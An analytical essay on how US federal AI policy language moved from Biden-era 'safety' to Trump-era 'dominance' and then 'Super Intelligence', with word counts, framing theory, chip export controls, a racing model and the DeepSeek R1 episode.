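# From safety to dominance: how and why the language of American AI policy changed

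## The two vocabularies and the documents that carried them

Between 2023 and 2026 the United States government changed the words it used to describe its policy on artificial intelligence (AI). On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order (EO) 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. Donald Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, Counsel Stack's online copy of part of the US Code. Three days later Trump signed EO 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). Its one-sentence section 2 makes it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global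 AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

Biden's and Trump's orders use the same legal definition of AI, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that humans set. Biden's order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, while Trump's fits on two sheets. They also give different reasons why a government should concern itself with such systems.

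### Two frames

Communication researchers would call each of these accounts a frame. The usual definition comes from *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm*, a 1993 article by the political communication scholar Robert Entman. Entman defines framing as selecting some aspects of an issue and making them more prominent in a text. The selection can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a text need not do all four. Omission matters as well, because readers who never read about a problem are unlikely to ask for its remedy.

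The safety framing describes AI policy as protecting people from harm by AI, and EO 14110 contains all four of Entman's elements. Biden defined the problem in the opening paragraph, where he warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, displace workers, stifle competition and endanger national security. A later definition adds models that could help amateurs make biological weapons or could escape human control through deception. The cause lies mostly with people. Biden wrote that AI reflects the principles of those who build and use it and the data behind it, so harm comes from careless or abusive deployment. The moral judgement is that developers and deployers must answer for what their systems do to others, above all to people who already face discrimination. The remedies he called for were standardised evaluations before deployment,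 labels on AI-generated content, enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, and a common approach to risk with other countries.

The dominance framing describes AI policy as a contest that the United States must lead and win, above all against China. The problem is that the country might lose its lead. Trump put this most plainly in a November 2025 order on AI for science, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which describes America as being in "a race for global technology dominance". The causes Trump named in EO 14179 were domestic. They were existing federal AI policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and AI systems with "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order does not mention China or any other rival by name. The judgement is that free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurs earned the American lead, and that government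 is wrong to get in their way. As a remedy, Trump told three senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under EO 14110. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy, and the advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan.

The race is with foreign countries, but in January 2025 Trump blamed domestic causes. Competition with China therefore explains only part of the new vocabulary.

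### The documents

The safety vocabulary had official backing before EO 14110. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House to have their systems tested internally and externally before release and to share what they learned about risks. EO 14110 followed in October and assigned work on AI to most of the federal bureaucracy. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the order's entry in Georgetown University's AGORA archive of AI policy, classifies it as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector, although the order required developers of the largest models to report to the government.

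Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the declaration acknowledged dangers from lost privacy to catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. The same week, the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology that would test advanced models and write guidance on testing. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies pledged to publish plans for handling severe risks from frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. China did not join the governments' statement, but Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, joined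 the company pledges.

EO 14179 opened the second period. In June 2025 the Commerce Department changed the AISI's name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in July the White House published the AI Action Plan that EO 14179 had called for. New Space Economy's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Promote Advanced AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) summarizes the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, domestic infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security.

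Trump returned to the dangers of AI on 2 June 2026 with EO 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order deals with cyber defence and includes a voluntary arrangement for showing the government "covered frontier models" before release. These are frontier models whose cyber abilities pass a threshold in a classified test. On 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI) in their writing. The administration uses the new term for all AI, although "superintelligence" usually means AI that surpasses humans.

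| Date | Document or event | Who acted | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Company commitments | Seven AI companies, with the White House | No one; voluntary |
| 30 October 2023 | EO 14110 | Biden | Federal agencies; reporting duties for some companies (revoked January 2025) |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit | Britain as host; the US and China both signed | No one; a political declaration |
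| November 2023 | AISI (CAISI from June 2025) | Commerce Department | No one; companies agree to testing |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit | South Korea and Britain as hosts | No one; statements and company pledges |
| 23 January 2025 | EO 14179 | Trump | Federal agencies |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | White House | No one directly; recommends steps to agencies |
| 2 June 2026 | EO 14409 | Trump | Federal agencies; companies take part voluntarily |
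| 29 September 2026 | "Super Intelligence" order | Trump | Executive agencies, in their non-statutory writing |

The reporting duties in EO 14110 are the only new legal duties that any document in the table places on private companies. The documents alone are therefore a poor guide to how tightly Washington governed AI under either administration.

### Where the framings overlap

Documents from both the Biden and Trump administrations mix the language of safety with the language of dominance. Biden wrote in EO 14110 that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment", and wanted the companies and technologies of the future "made in America". Trump's 2025 Action Plan recommends that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and support research on controlling AI systems. In EO 14409,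 Trump promised an effort to enhance "both our national security and our global AI dominance". *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service explainer for members of Congress, describes that order as framing AI both as a strategic asset and as an emerging means of attack.

The texts differ in how they connect leadership to safeguards. In 2023, Biden counted safeguards as part of American leadership, which he wrote "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes" but also means pioneering the systems needed to deploy technology responsibly. In January 2025, Trump treated his predecessor's rules as an obstacle to that leadership. By June 2026, protection against AI-enabled hacking had become part of what dominance required. But EO 14409 does not address discrimination, workers' rights or consumer protection, all of which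 were on Biden's list, so "security" in 2026 covers much less than "safe, secure, and trustworthy" did.

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, argued that the two framings conflict directly. One calls for slower development under global collective control, and the other calls for national acceleration with as little advance regulation as possible. On this reading, EO 14409 is incoherent because Trump praised light regulation in section 1 but, in section 3, gave security agencies a role in examining models before release.

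The argument works well against the purest form of each story, because a worldwide slowdown and an all-out national race are incompatible. But neither president adopted the pure form. Biden did not order a halt to AI development, and the access that Trump asked for lasts up to 30 days. A government can want its companies to be first and also want to know what their models can do to a power grid. The two goals conflict more in foreign policy. Biden proposed to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors", which is hard to combine with staying ahead of those competitors, since shared safety work can involve shared knowledge. But his administration was also restricting the sale of advanced chips to China at the time.

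### Telling a change of substance from a change of language

Those chip restrictions are one reason to doubt that policy changed as much as vocabulary did. Export controls on semiconductors, which require a licence to send listed goods to certain countries or buyers, began under Trump in 2020. Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times, and the second Trump administration signalled that it would simplify rather than abolish them. Siddiqui and colleagues judged that the most notable shift under the second Trump administration "thus far" was in framing, and that much of the underlying policy had continued. They published in June 2025, before the Action Plan and a year before EO 14409, so their judgement is a hypothesis for the later period.

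Testing it means asking the same things of each policy area, from chip exports to rules on bias:

- Did anyone's legal duties change?
- Did the government gain or lose powers, or start using old ones differently?
- Did money or staff move?
- Did companies do anything differently?

If any answer is yes, the substance changed, though perhaps only slightly; otherwise, only the language did.

The "Super Intelligence" order renames AI but keeps its legal definition. It defines the new term by pointing to 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), the same section that Biden used in 2023. Existing regulations and contracts can therefore stay as they are, as the privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. Trump justified the new name by the power of the technology, writing that today's systems represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence" (quoted in Giella,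 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Governments have only partly adopted the term. Giella found a State Department page that presents an initiative as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times further down, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose legislation on a federal definition of SI, which could change the legal definition if Congress passed it.

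EO 14179 is harder to classify. Trump had already revoked Biden's order when he signed this one, which places no duties on companies. It started a review, and its practical effect depended on which guidance, programmes and posts agencies then cut or kept. Counting changed words or reading the order closely cannot show that effect.

The government's actions sometimes do not match the language of its documents. In section 3(c) of EO 14409, Trump stated that the section should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, according to the Internet Governance Project, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for every user. The restriction ended on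 30 June. Congress had passed no new law in the meantime, and the department had applied an existing power to a new target.

Companies can change their conduct even when no new legal duty requires it. Critics of the arrangement in EO 14409 called it voluntary in name only, because the government could retaliate against a firm that refused and business customers might avoid any model that had not been through federal review. If they are right, a request can have much the same effect as a rule, and someone looking only for new legal duties would miss it.

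A change in substance may also have had causes other than the change in framing. The Internet Governance Project traces EO 14409 to the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software flaws. A president who still used the word "safety" would have faced the same model and might well have asked for the same early look at it.

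## How the wording of federal AI documents changed

In February 2019, in EO 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's scientific, technological and economic "leadership position" in AI. In January 2025, in EO 14179, he kept both verbs but replaced the leadership position with "global AI dominance". Because Trump issued both orders, the change of party in the White House cannot by itself explain the stronger noun.

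### The stated aims

Trump signed a second AI order, EO 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*, in December 2020, near the end of his first term. Biden followed EO 14110 with a national security memorandum in October 2024 on how defence and intelligence agencies should adopt AI. The table lists their aims alongside those of the later documents.

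| Document | President and date | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| EO 13859 | Trump, February 2019 | "Sustain and enhance" American leadership in AI |
| EO 13960 | Trump, December 2020 | Earn public trust in federal agencies' own use of AI |
| EO 14110 | Biden, October 2023 | "Advance and govern" AI under eight principles |
| National security memorandum | Biden, October 2024 | Lead the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI; use AI for national security; build international governance |
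| EO 14179 | Trump, January 2025 | "Sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" |
| AI Action Plan | Trump, July 2025 | Win a race for global dominance in AI |
| EO 14409 | Trump, June 2026 | Promote "AI innovation and security" |
| EO 14434, the "Super Intelligence" order | Trump, September 2026 | Give AI a name that fits its growing abilities |

Trump and Biden had both sought American leadership in AI before EO 14179, and the word "leadership" appears in the titles of the 2019 order, the 2024 memorandum and EO 14179 itself. Trump was also already worried about rivals in 2019, when he wanted to stop strategic competitors from acquiring American AI technology.

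Presidents of both parties have used "trustworthy" in the titles of AI orders. Trump's 2020 order also set out nine principles for federal agencies' use of AI, one of which was that it should be "safe, secure, and resilient". All three adjectives in the title of Biden's order, "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy", had therefore appeared in Trump's order three years earlier. Trump applied them only to the government's own systems, excluding those used for defence and intelligence, while Biden applied them to AI as a whole, including what private companies build.

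Biden and Trump both used the word "bias", but with different meanings. Biden listed it next to discrimination, as a harm that careless use of AI could make worse. In EO 14179, Trump wrote of "ideological bias", meaning a political slant in the systems themselves.

The word "dominance" spread after January 2025. The White House titled the Action Plan *Winning the Race* and opened it by claiming that the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In December 2025 Trump began his order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), by writing that American leadership in AI would promote security "and dominance across many domains", presenting dominance as one result of leadership.

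By June 2026, the word "dominance" no longer appeared in the statement of policy. Trump used it once in EO 14409, in a passage about cybersecurity, and then declared a policy of promoting innovation and security. The White House did not present this as a change of course. Its fact sheet for the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins its list of the president's achievements with the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

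### An older slogan

Trump used the word "dominance" about energy long before he used it about AI. Campaigning in North Dakota in May 2016, he promised to make "American energy dominance" a goal of economic and foreign policy. As president, in a June 2017 speech at the Department of Energy, he set it above the older goal of energy independence, which meant that the United States would not need foreign oil. Dominance meant producing enough fuel to sell to other countries.

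Trump used the slogan more widely in his second term. In February 2025, three weeks after EO 14179, he created a National Energy Dominance Council, and that spring he signed orders on "maritime dominance" and "drone dominance". The White House fact sheet on the renaming of AI, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), appears on a web page whose site menu includes "Restoring Maritime Dominance". The menu's entry for AI is "Lead the World in AI".

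Some of the move from "leadership" to "dominance" therefore reflects Trump's usual wording, and not every use of "dominance" comes with a new theory of AI. But that doesn't explain the timing. Trump was already promising energy dominance in 2017, yet in 2019 he still asked only for leadership in AI. Something changed after 2019 that made the stronger word seem right for AI too.

### A count of two orders

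As printed in the Federal Register, EO 14179 has about 650 words and EO 14409 about 1,170. The table groups words by stem, so "secure", "security" and "cybersecurity" count together. It leaves out the titles of orders and the standard legal phrases at the end, such as "any right or benefit". Texts of different lengths can be compared by dividing each count by the number of words and multiplying by 1,000. For example, three uses in 650 words is a rate of 4.6 per 1,000.

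| Word family | EO 14179: uses | Per 1,000 words | EO 14409: uses | Per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| secure, security | 3 | 4.6 | 22 | 18.8 |
| trust | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.7 |
| risk | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| rights, equity, bias | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| lead, leadership | 3 | 4.6 | 2 | 1.7 |
| dominance | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| win, race | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither EO 14179 nor EO 14409 contains "safe" or "safety" in any form. That is unsurprising in EO 14179, which Trump wrote to undo Biden's policy. It is more striking in EO 14409, where he arranged a kind of safety testing under another name by asking developers to show the government their most capable models before release.

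Security terms are frequent in EO 14409, but ten of the 22 uses are in official names, such as the Secretary of Homeland Security. Without them, the rate falls from 18.8 to 10.3. Half of the remaining twelve are "cybersecurity". EO 14179 has only three uses, of which one is in an adviser's title, one is the verb in "secure a brighter future", and one is in "national security".

Both uses of "trust" in EO 14409 are in the phrase "trusted partners", meaning organisations that get early access to a model, whereas Biden used "trustworthy" to describe the technology. The order's only use of "risk" is in "insider-risk", the danger that someone with access to a model leaks or steals it. Biden warned in 2023 that irresponsible use of AI could "pose risks to national security", while Trump wrote that advanced AI would "introduce new national security considerations".

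Biden's order is too long and varied for a fair comparison with either of these, since most of its 36 pages are definitions, deadlines and instructions to particular agencies. Its opening section is a better match for the opening of EO 14409. In about 235 words, Biden used "safely" once, "risks" twice and words for security four times. In about 215 words, Trump used words for security five times and no words for safety or risk. Biden's opening alone understates how much he wrote about safety, because his second section sets out eight principles, the first of which is that AI must be safe and secure.

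The counts are so small that one more occurrence in EO 14179 would raise its rate by 1.5 per 1,000 words, so the apparent fall in "dominance" between the two orders is not meaningful.

The number of times a word appears in an order is also a poor guide to its effect. Trump used "dominance" only once in EO 14179, but he put it in section 2, which the order refers back to three times. The order required agencies' work under Biden's order to be judged against "the policy set forth in section 2" and the budget office to revise two memoranda to fit that policy. This made "dominance" the standard for deciding which of Biden's measures would survive. No instruction depends on "leadership", which occurs three times in the same order, or on the single use of "dominance" in EO 14409.

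*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) uses a more careful method than a hand count. It measures how strongly AI policies emphasise five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. The researchers combined the views of subject-matter experts with computer analysis of policy texts to write a rubric for each goal, working with sets of 10 to 28 documents.

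One of their tools is a standard weighting called TF-IDF, which gives a word a high score if it appears often in one document and in few others. In the simplest version, the weight is the word's frequency in the document multiplied by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of documents and *n* is the number that contain the word. A word found in every document has a weight of zero, because log 1 is zero. In a collection of presidential AI orders, "leadership" would have a low weight and "dominance" a high one.

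The team also compares each policy with the rubrics using cosine similarity. This method treats a text as a list of word weights and measures how closely the proportions in two lists agree, from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical proportions. Duplicating a document's text would not change its score, so length matters much less than in a raw count.

Carvão and colleagues say their method measures emphasis and does not judge whether a policy works or is desirable. They also argue that no such framework can be neutral, because somebody has to choose what to measure. Their scheme, for example, treats "safety and security" as a single goal, although the use of the two words diverged between 2023 and 2026. An order focused on cybersecurity could therefore score well on that goal without containing the word "safety". The hand count has a similar flaw because it groups "bias" with "rights",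 and so counts Trump's complaint about ideology together with Biden's about discrimination.

### New terms for NIST's partners

The vocabulary of EO 14179 reached working scientists in about six weeks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency that housed the AISI, worked with a consortium of outside organisations whose members sign a cooperative research agreement. In early March 2025 NIST sent them a new version of the agreement. According to a Wired report, reprinted by the EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, the new version dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of members. NIST instead asked them to prioritise reducing ideological bias, "to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Section 2 of EO 14179 had listed those two goals in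 the same order.

Some accounts overstate the episode. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* says NIST instructed scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives, which would be close to banning the words. The EMEA Tribune's report describes a milder change, in which NIST rewrote its own list of what it wants from partners. Members could still study fairness, but NIST no longer asked them to.

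NIST also dropped its request for tools to authenticate content, track its origin and label what AI had generated. Biden had treated such labels as one of the main remedies for AI-made deception. The agency added an interest in "America's global AI position". The work that the government wanted done changed along with the language, though the agreement bound only organisations that had chosen to join.

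Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive raised questions about how Republican priorities might shape the study and evaluation of powerful AI at NIST, which has long guarded its apolitical reputation. "Ideological bias" is also hard to measure, because people of different politics disagree about what an unbiased answer would be. They disagree about some definitions of fairness too, so the old agreement had some of the same problem.

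### From artificial to "super"

Trump next proposed renaming AI itself, a change unrelated to safety or dominance. At the United Nations in September 2026, he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). EO 14434 followed on 29 September, about a week after the speech, and its text cites no other consultation.

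Trump wrote in the order that current systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use. The term dates from 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy used it in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Trump also wrote that frontier systems do more than imitate human intelligence and increasingly amplify human ingenuity.

The argument fits frontier models much better than it fits all the systems the order covers. EO 14434 keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which Counsel Stack's copy of the statute dates to 1 January 2021. That definition is broad enough to include a bank's fraud filter, so the filter now counts as Super Intelligence for federal purposes, even though it does not exceed what people envisioned in 1955.

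Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) also points to a political explanation, quoting Politico's description of the order as an effort "to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein in its development". Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Trump signed it after a White House summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord the same day. That timing fits the political explanation but doesn't prove a motive. Trump's own complaint that "artificial" sounds fake is also about image, so the two explanations are similar. He also likes renaming things, and had already ordered new names for the Gulf of Mexico and the Department of Defense.

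The order covers letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". NIST soon posted a notice that it was updating its communications, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The firm warned that federal language might diverge from the terms used in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules. A company that does business with the federal government may then have to use two names for the same system.

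Giella found that most officials were complying by December 2026, but not consistently. The Department of Energy announced research awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the twelve projects it listed had "AI" in their names. Trump called people who still used the old term "the enemy". On 4 December he defended "super" as more accurate, then conceded that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care.

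On 30 September, a day after Trump signed his order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed his own order to keep the old term (WORLD, *Dueling Trump, Newsom executive orders spar over tech terminology*, 2026). Newsom's order applies regardless of any "rebranded or different terminology" the federal government uses. He argued that a new name neither reduces the technology's risks nor improves its regulation, according to Carrasco's *Gavin Newsom desafía a Trump* (2026). That is true, but Trump had not claimed that it would do either.

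Congress has not adopted the term, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted in December that it would not. He wrote that starting in 2027, members would use "SI" only for a frontier language model at or near real superintelligence. That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, by which he meant a dangerous technology that could escape control. A ban that used the definition of "Super Intelligence" in Trump's order would also outlaw the fraud filter.

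## Competition with China as a reason for AI policy

Between 2019, when Trump called for American leadership in AI, and 2025, when he called for dominance, rivalry with China became one of the most common reasons given in Washington for AI policy. The rivalry may help explain the change from "leadership" to "dominance", but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Biden's advisers made the same argument and his administration wrote about AI very differently.

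### The race before 2025

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. It wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time). It also wanted laws, ethical norms and a way of assessing AI safety in place by 2025.

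American officials understood the 2030 target to mean that China intended to overtake the United States. China was then far behind. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared the two countries' hardware, data, research and companies, and estimated that China's overall AI capacity was about half of America's.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, while Republicans controlled both houses. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google and a donor to Democrats. In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners warned that China could become the world leader in AI within a decade. They wanted non-defence spending on AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026 and the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. They also recommended asking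 China and Russia to promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told a conference run by Schmidt's next organisation that the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead no longer suited the times. He argued that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He said this more than a year before Biden signed EO 14110, and it is hard to distinguish from a call for dominance.

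Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department turned the policy into rules. Earlier controls had targeted particular companies. In 2020 Trump's officials had cut the telecoms firm Huawei off from chips that foreign factories made with American technology, and had then restricted sales to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. The new rules applied to the whole of China and restricted chips by performance. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second and also scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI, performs 624 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992 (624 × 8), just over the threshold. The department also restricted sales to China of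 the machines needed to make such chips, and barred Americans from helping China's most advanced chip factories without a licence.

The idea came partly from researchers. Ben Buchanan argued in *The AI Triad* (2020) that AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power, and that export controls work better on computing power than on the other two. Saif Khan, his colleague at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote a series of papers recommending controls on chipmaking equipment. Both later worked on technology policy in Biden's White House. In February 2025, the Internet Governance Project traced the legal basis for the rules to the Export Control Reform Act, which Trump signed in 2018. It listed the rules with other measures that presidents of both parties had taken against Chinese technology, including limits on investment between the United States and China.

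The Commerce Department justified the 2022 export controls by citing China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. It did not argue that Chinese AI might escape human control, or that slowing China down would make AI safer for everyone. The controls and the safety agenda began as separate policies, and Biden's team only later connected them.

The race language grew stronger in Biden's last three months in office. In his national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, Biden warned that the United States could lose ground to strategic competitors unless its agencies adopted AI with "responsible speed". In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose twelve members are appointed by leaders of both parties in Congress, went further and recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Its purpose,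 as Kraus (2025) recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, would be "racing to and acquiring" AI able to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The commissioners also wanted the Pentagon to give AI its highest priority rating for supplies. A year later, Trump compared his Genesis Mission for AI in science to the Manhattan Project.

Biden signed his last major order on AI on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. He told the Departments of Defense and Energy to each find at least three sites on federal land where private companies could build large AI data centres. The companies were to pay the costs, match their electricity use with clean power and meet security standards. Biden argued that building at home would keep powerful systems out of adversaries' hands and avoid dependence on foreign infrastructure. Trump revoked EO 14110 on his first day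 back in office but left this order in place until July 2025, when he replaced it with one that kept the offer of federal land and dropped the clean power conditions.

### Racing and safety

Sullivan explained how the two aims fitted together in a speech on the day Biden signed the memorandum. He argued that soldiers and officials are slow to use systems they do not trust, so testing and clear rules would speed up adoption. Biden followed the same reasoning in the memorandum, telling intelligence agencies to watch for foreign threats to American AI companies and making the AISI the companies' main point of contact for voluntary safety testing.

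A country can spend time on testing without losing first place only if it is far ahead of its rivals. If that is right, withholding chips from China also gives the United States more time to be cautious.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who study the risks of advanced AI, had modelled a race of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a skill level *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. More safety makes a team slower, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gains 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, which ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

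Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by a margin Δ and chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It will accept defeat as long as *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The highest safety level at which the leader stays ahead is therefore Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, this maximum is 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If enmity rises to 1, the maximum falls to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

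The model supports Sullivan's wish for a large lead, because safety rises with the size of the lead, Δ. But in the model, chip controls that doubled both the American lead and the enmity would not improve safety. The exact numbers mean little, because states, unlike the model's teams, do not have known levels of skill, and a real race may have no single finish. Still, the formula shows that the Biden team's position depended on being able to hold China back without making the rivalry much more bitter.

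In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race could do harm even if no race was under way. People who believe they are in a race for decisive advantage have a reason to cut corners on safety and to treat proposals for cooperation as weakness, and rivals who hear them have a reason to start racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended describing AI as a shared project with benefits for many countries. Biden tried to use the language of both competition and cooperation, and his officials negotiated with China while they tightened export controls.

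### DeepSeek and the order of events

The race suddenly seemed much closer in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory owned by a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek had trained it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted mathematics and programming problems many times, a program checked the results, and training made the successful lines of reasoning more likely. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1, the leading American reasoning model then on sale, on several tests of mathematics and code. Anyone could download R1, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

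News reports often gave the cost of R1 as less than $6 million. That figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the earlier model on which it built R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The training was efficient, but this sum covered only one training run. DeepSeek stated plainly that it left out earlier research and failed experiments. It also left out salaries, the price of buying the chips and the further training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek's servers alone had cost about $1.6 billion.

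Investors feared that cheap models would reduce demand for expensive chips. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any American company up to then.

Fear of China set off by this event cannot explain why EO 14179 moved away from safety, because the dates rule it out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The Republican platform promises to repeal Biden's AI order |
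| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; Trump revokes EO 14110 |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs EO 14179, with "global AI dominance" as its aim |
| 26 January 2025 | The investor Marc Andreessen calls R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" |
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares fall 17% |

Trump signed the order four days before the crash and had promised during the campaign to repeal Biden's. R1 had been out for only three days, and the order does not mention China or foreign models. Some of Trump's advisers may have known about V3 in December, but he had made the promise five months earlier. The campaign platform did not contain the phrase "global AI dominance", however, so the campaign explains the repeal better than it explains the word "dominance". Trump did not need DeepSeek to see China as a competitor. He had named it as one on 21 January, when he announced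 a large data-centre project with OpenAI and other companies.

Even Andreessen's comparison of R1 to Sputnik, which gave the episode its name, came before the crash. He posted it on the Sunday, when American markets were closed, although Kraus presents it as a response to Nvidia's losses. Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, had alarmed Americans into spending more on science and missiles.

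### What the shock changed

Trump himself was calm. On the day of the crash he told House Republicans that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. When a reporter later asked whether DeepSeek threatened national security, he said no. He called it "a very good development, not a bad development", because AI would now cost less than people had thought. The Internet Governance Project praised this reply as pragmatic and asked whether the president could restrain a Congress in which both parties tended to put national security above economic competition.

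Members of Congress reacted much more strongly. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China, restrict joint research with Chinese organisations and prohibit some investment in Chinese AI. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee on competition with China asked the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, to consider further controls on the chips DeepSeek relied on. Companies also began citing DeepSeek in their lobbying, some to argue for lighter regulation and others for tighter controls.

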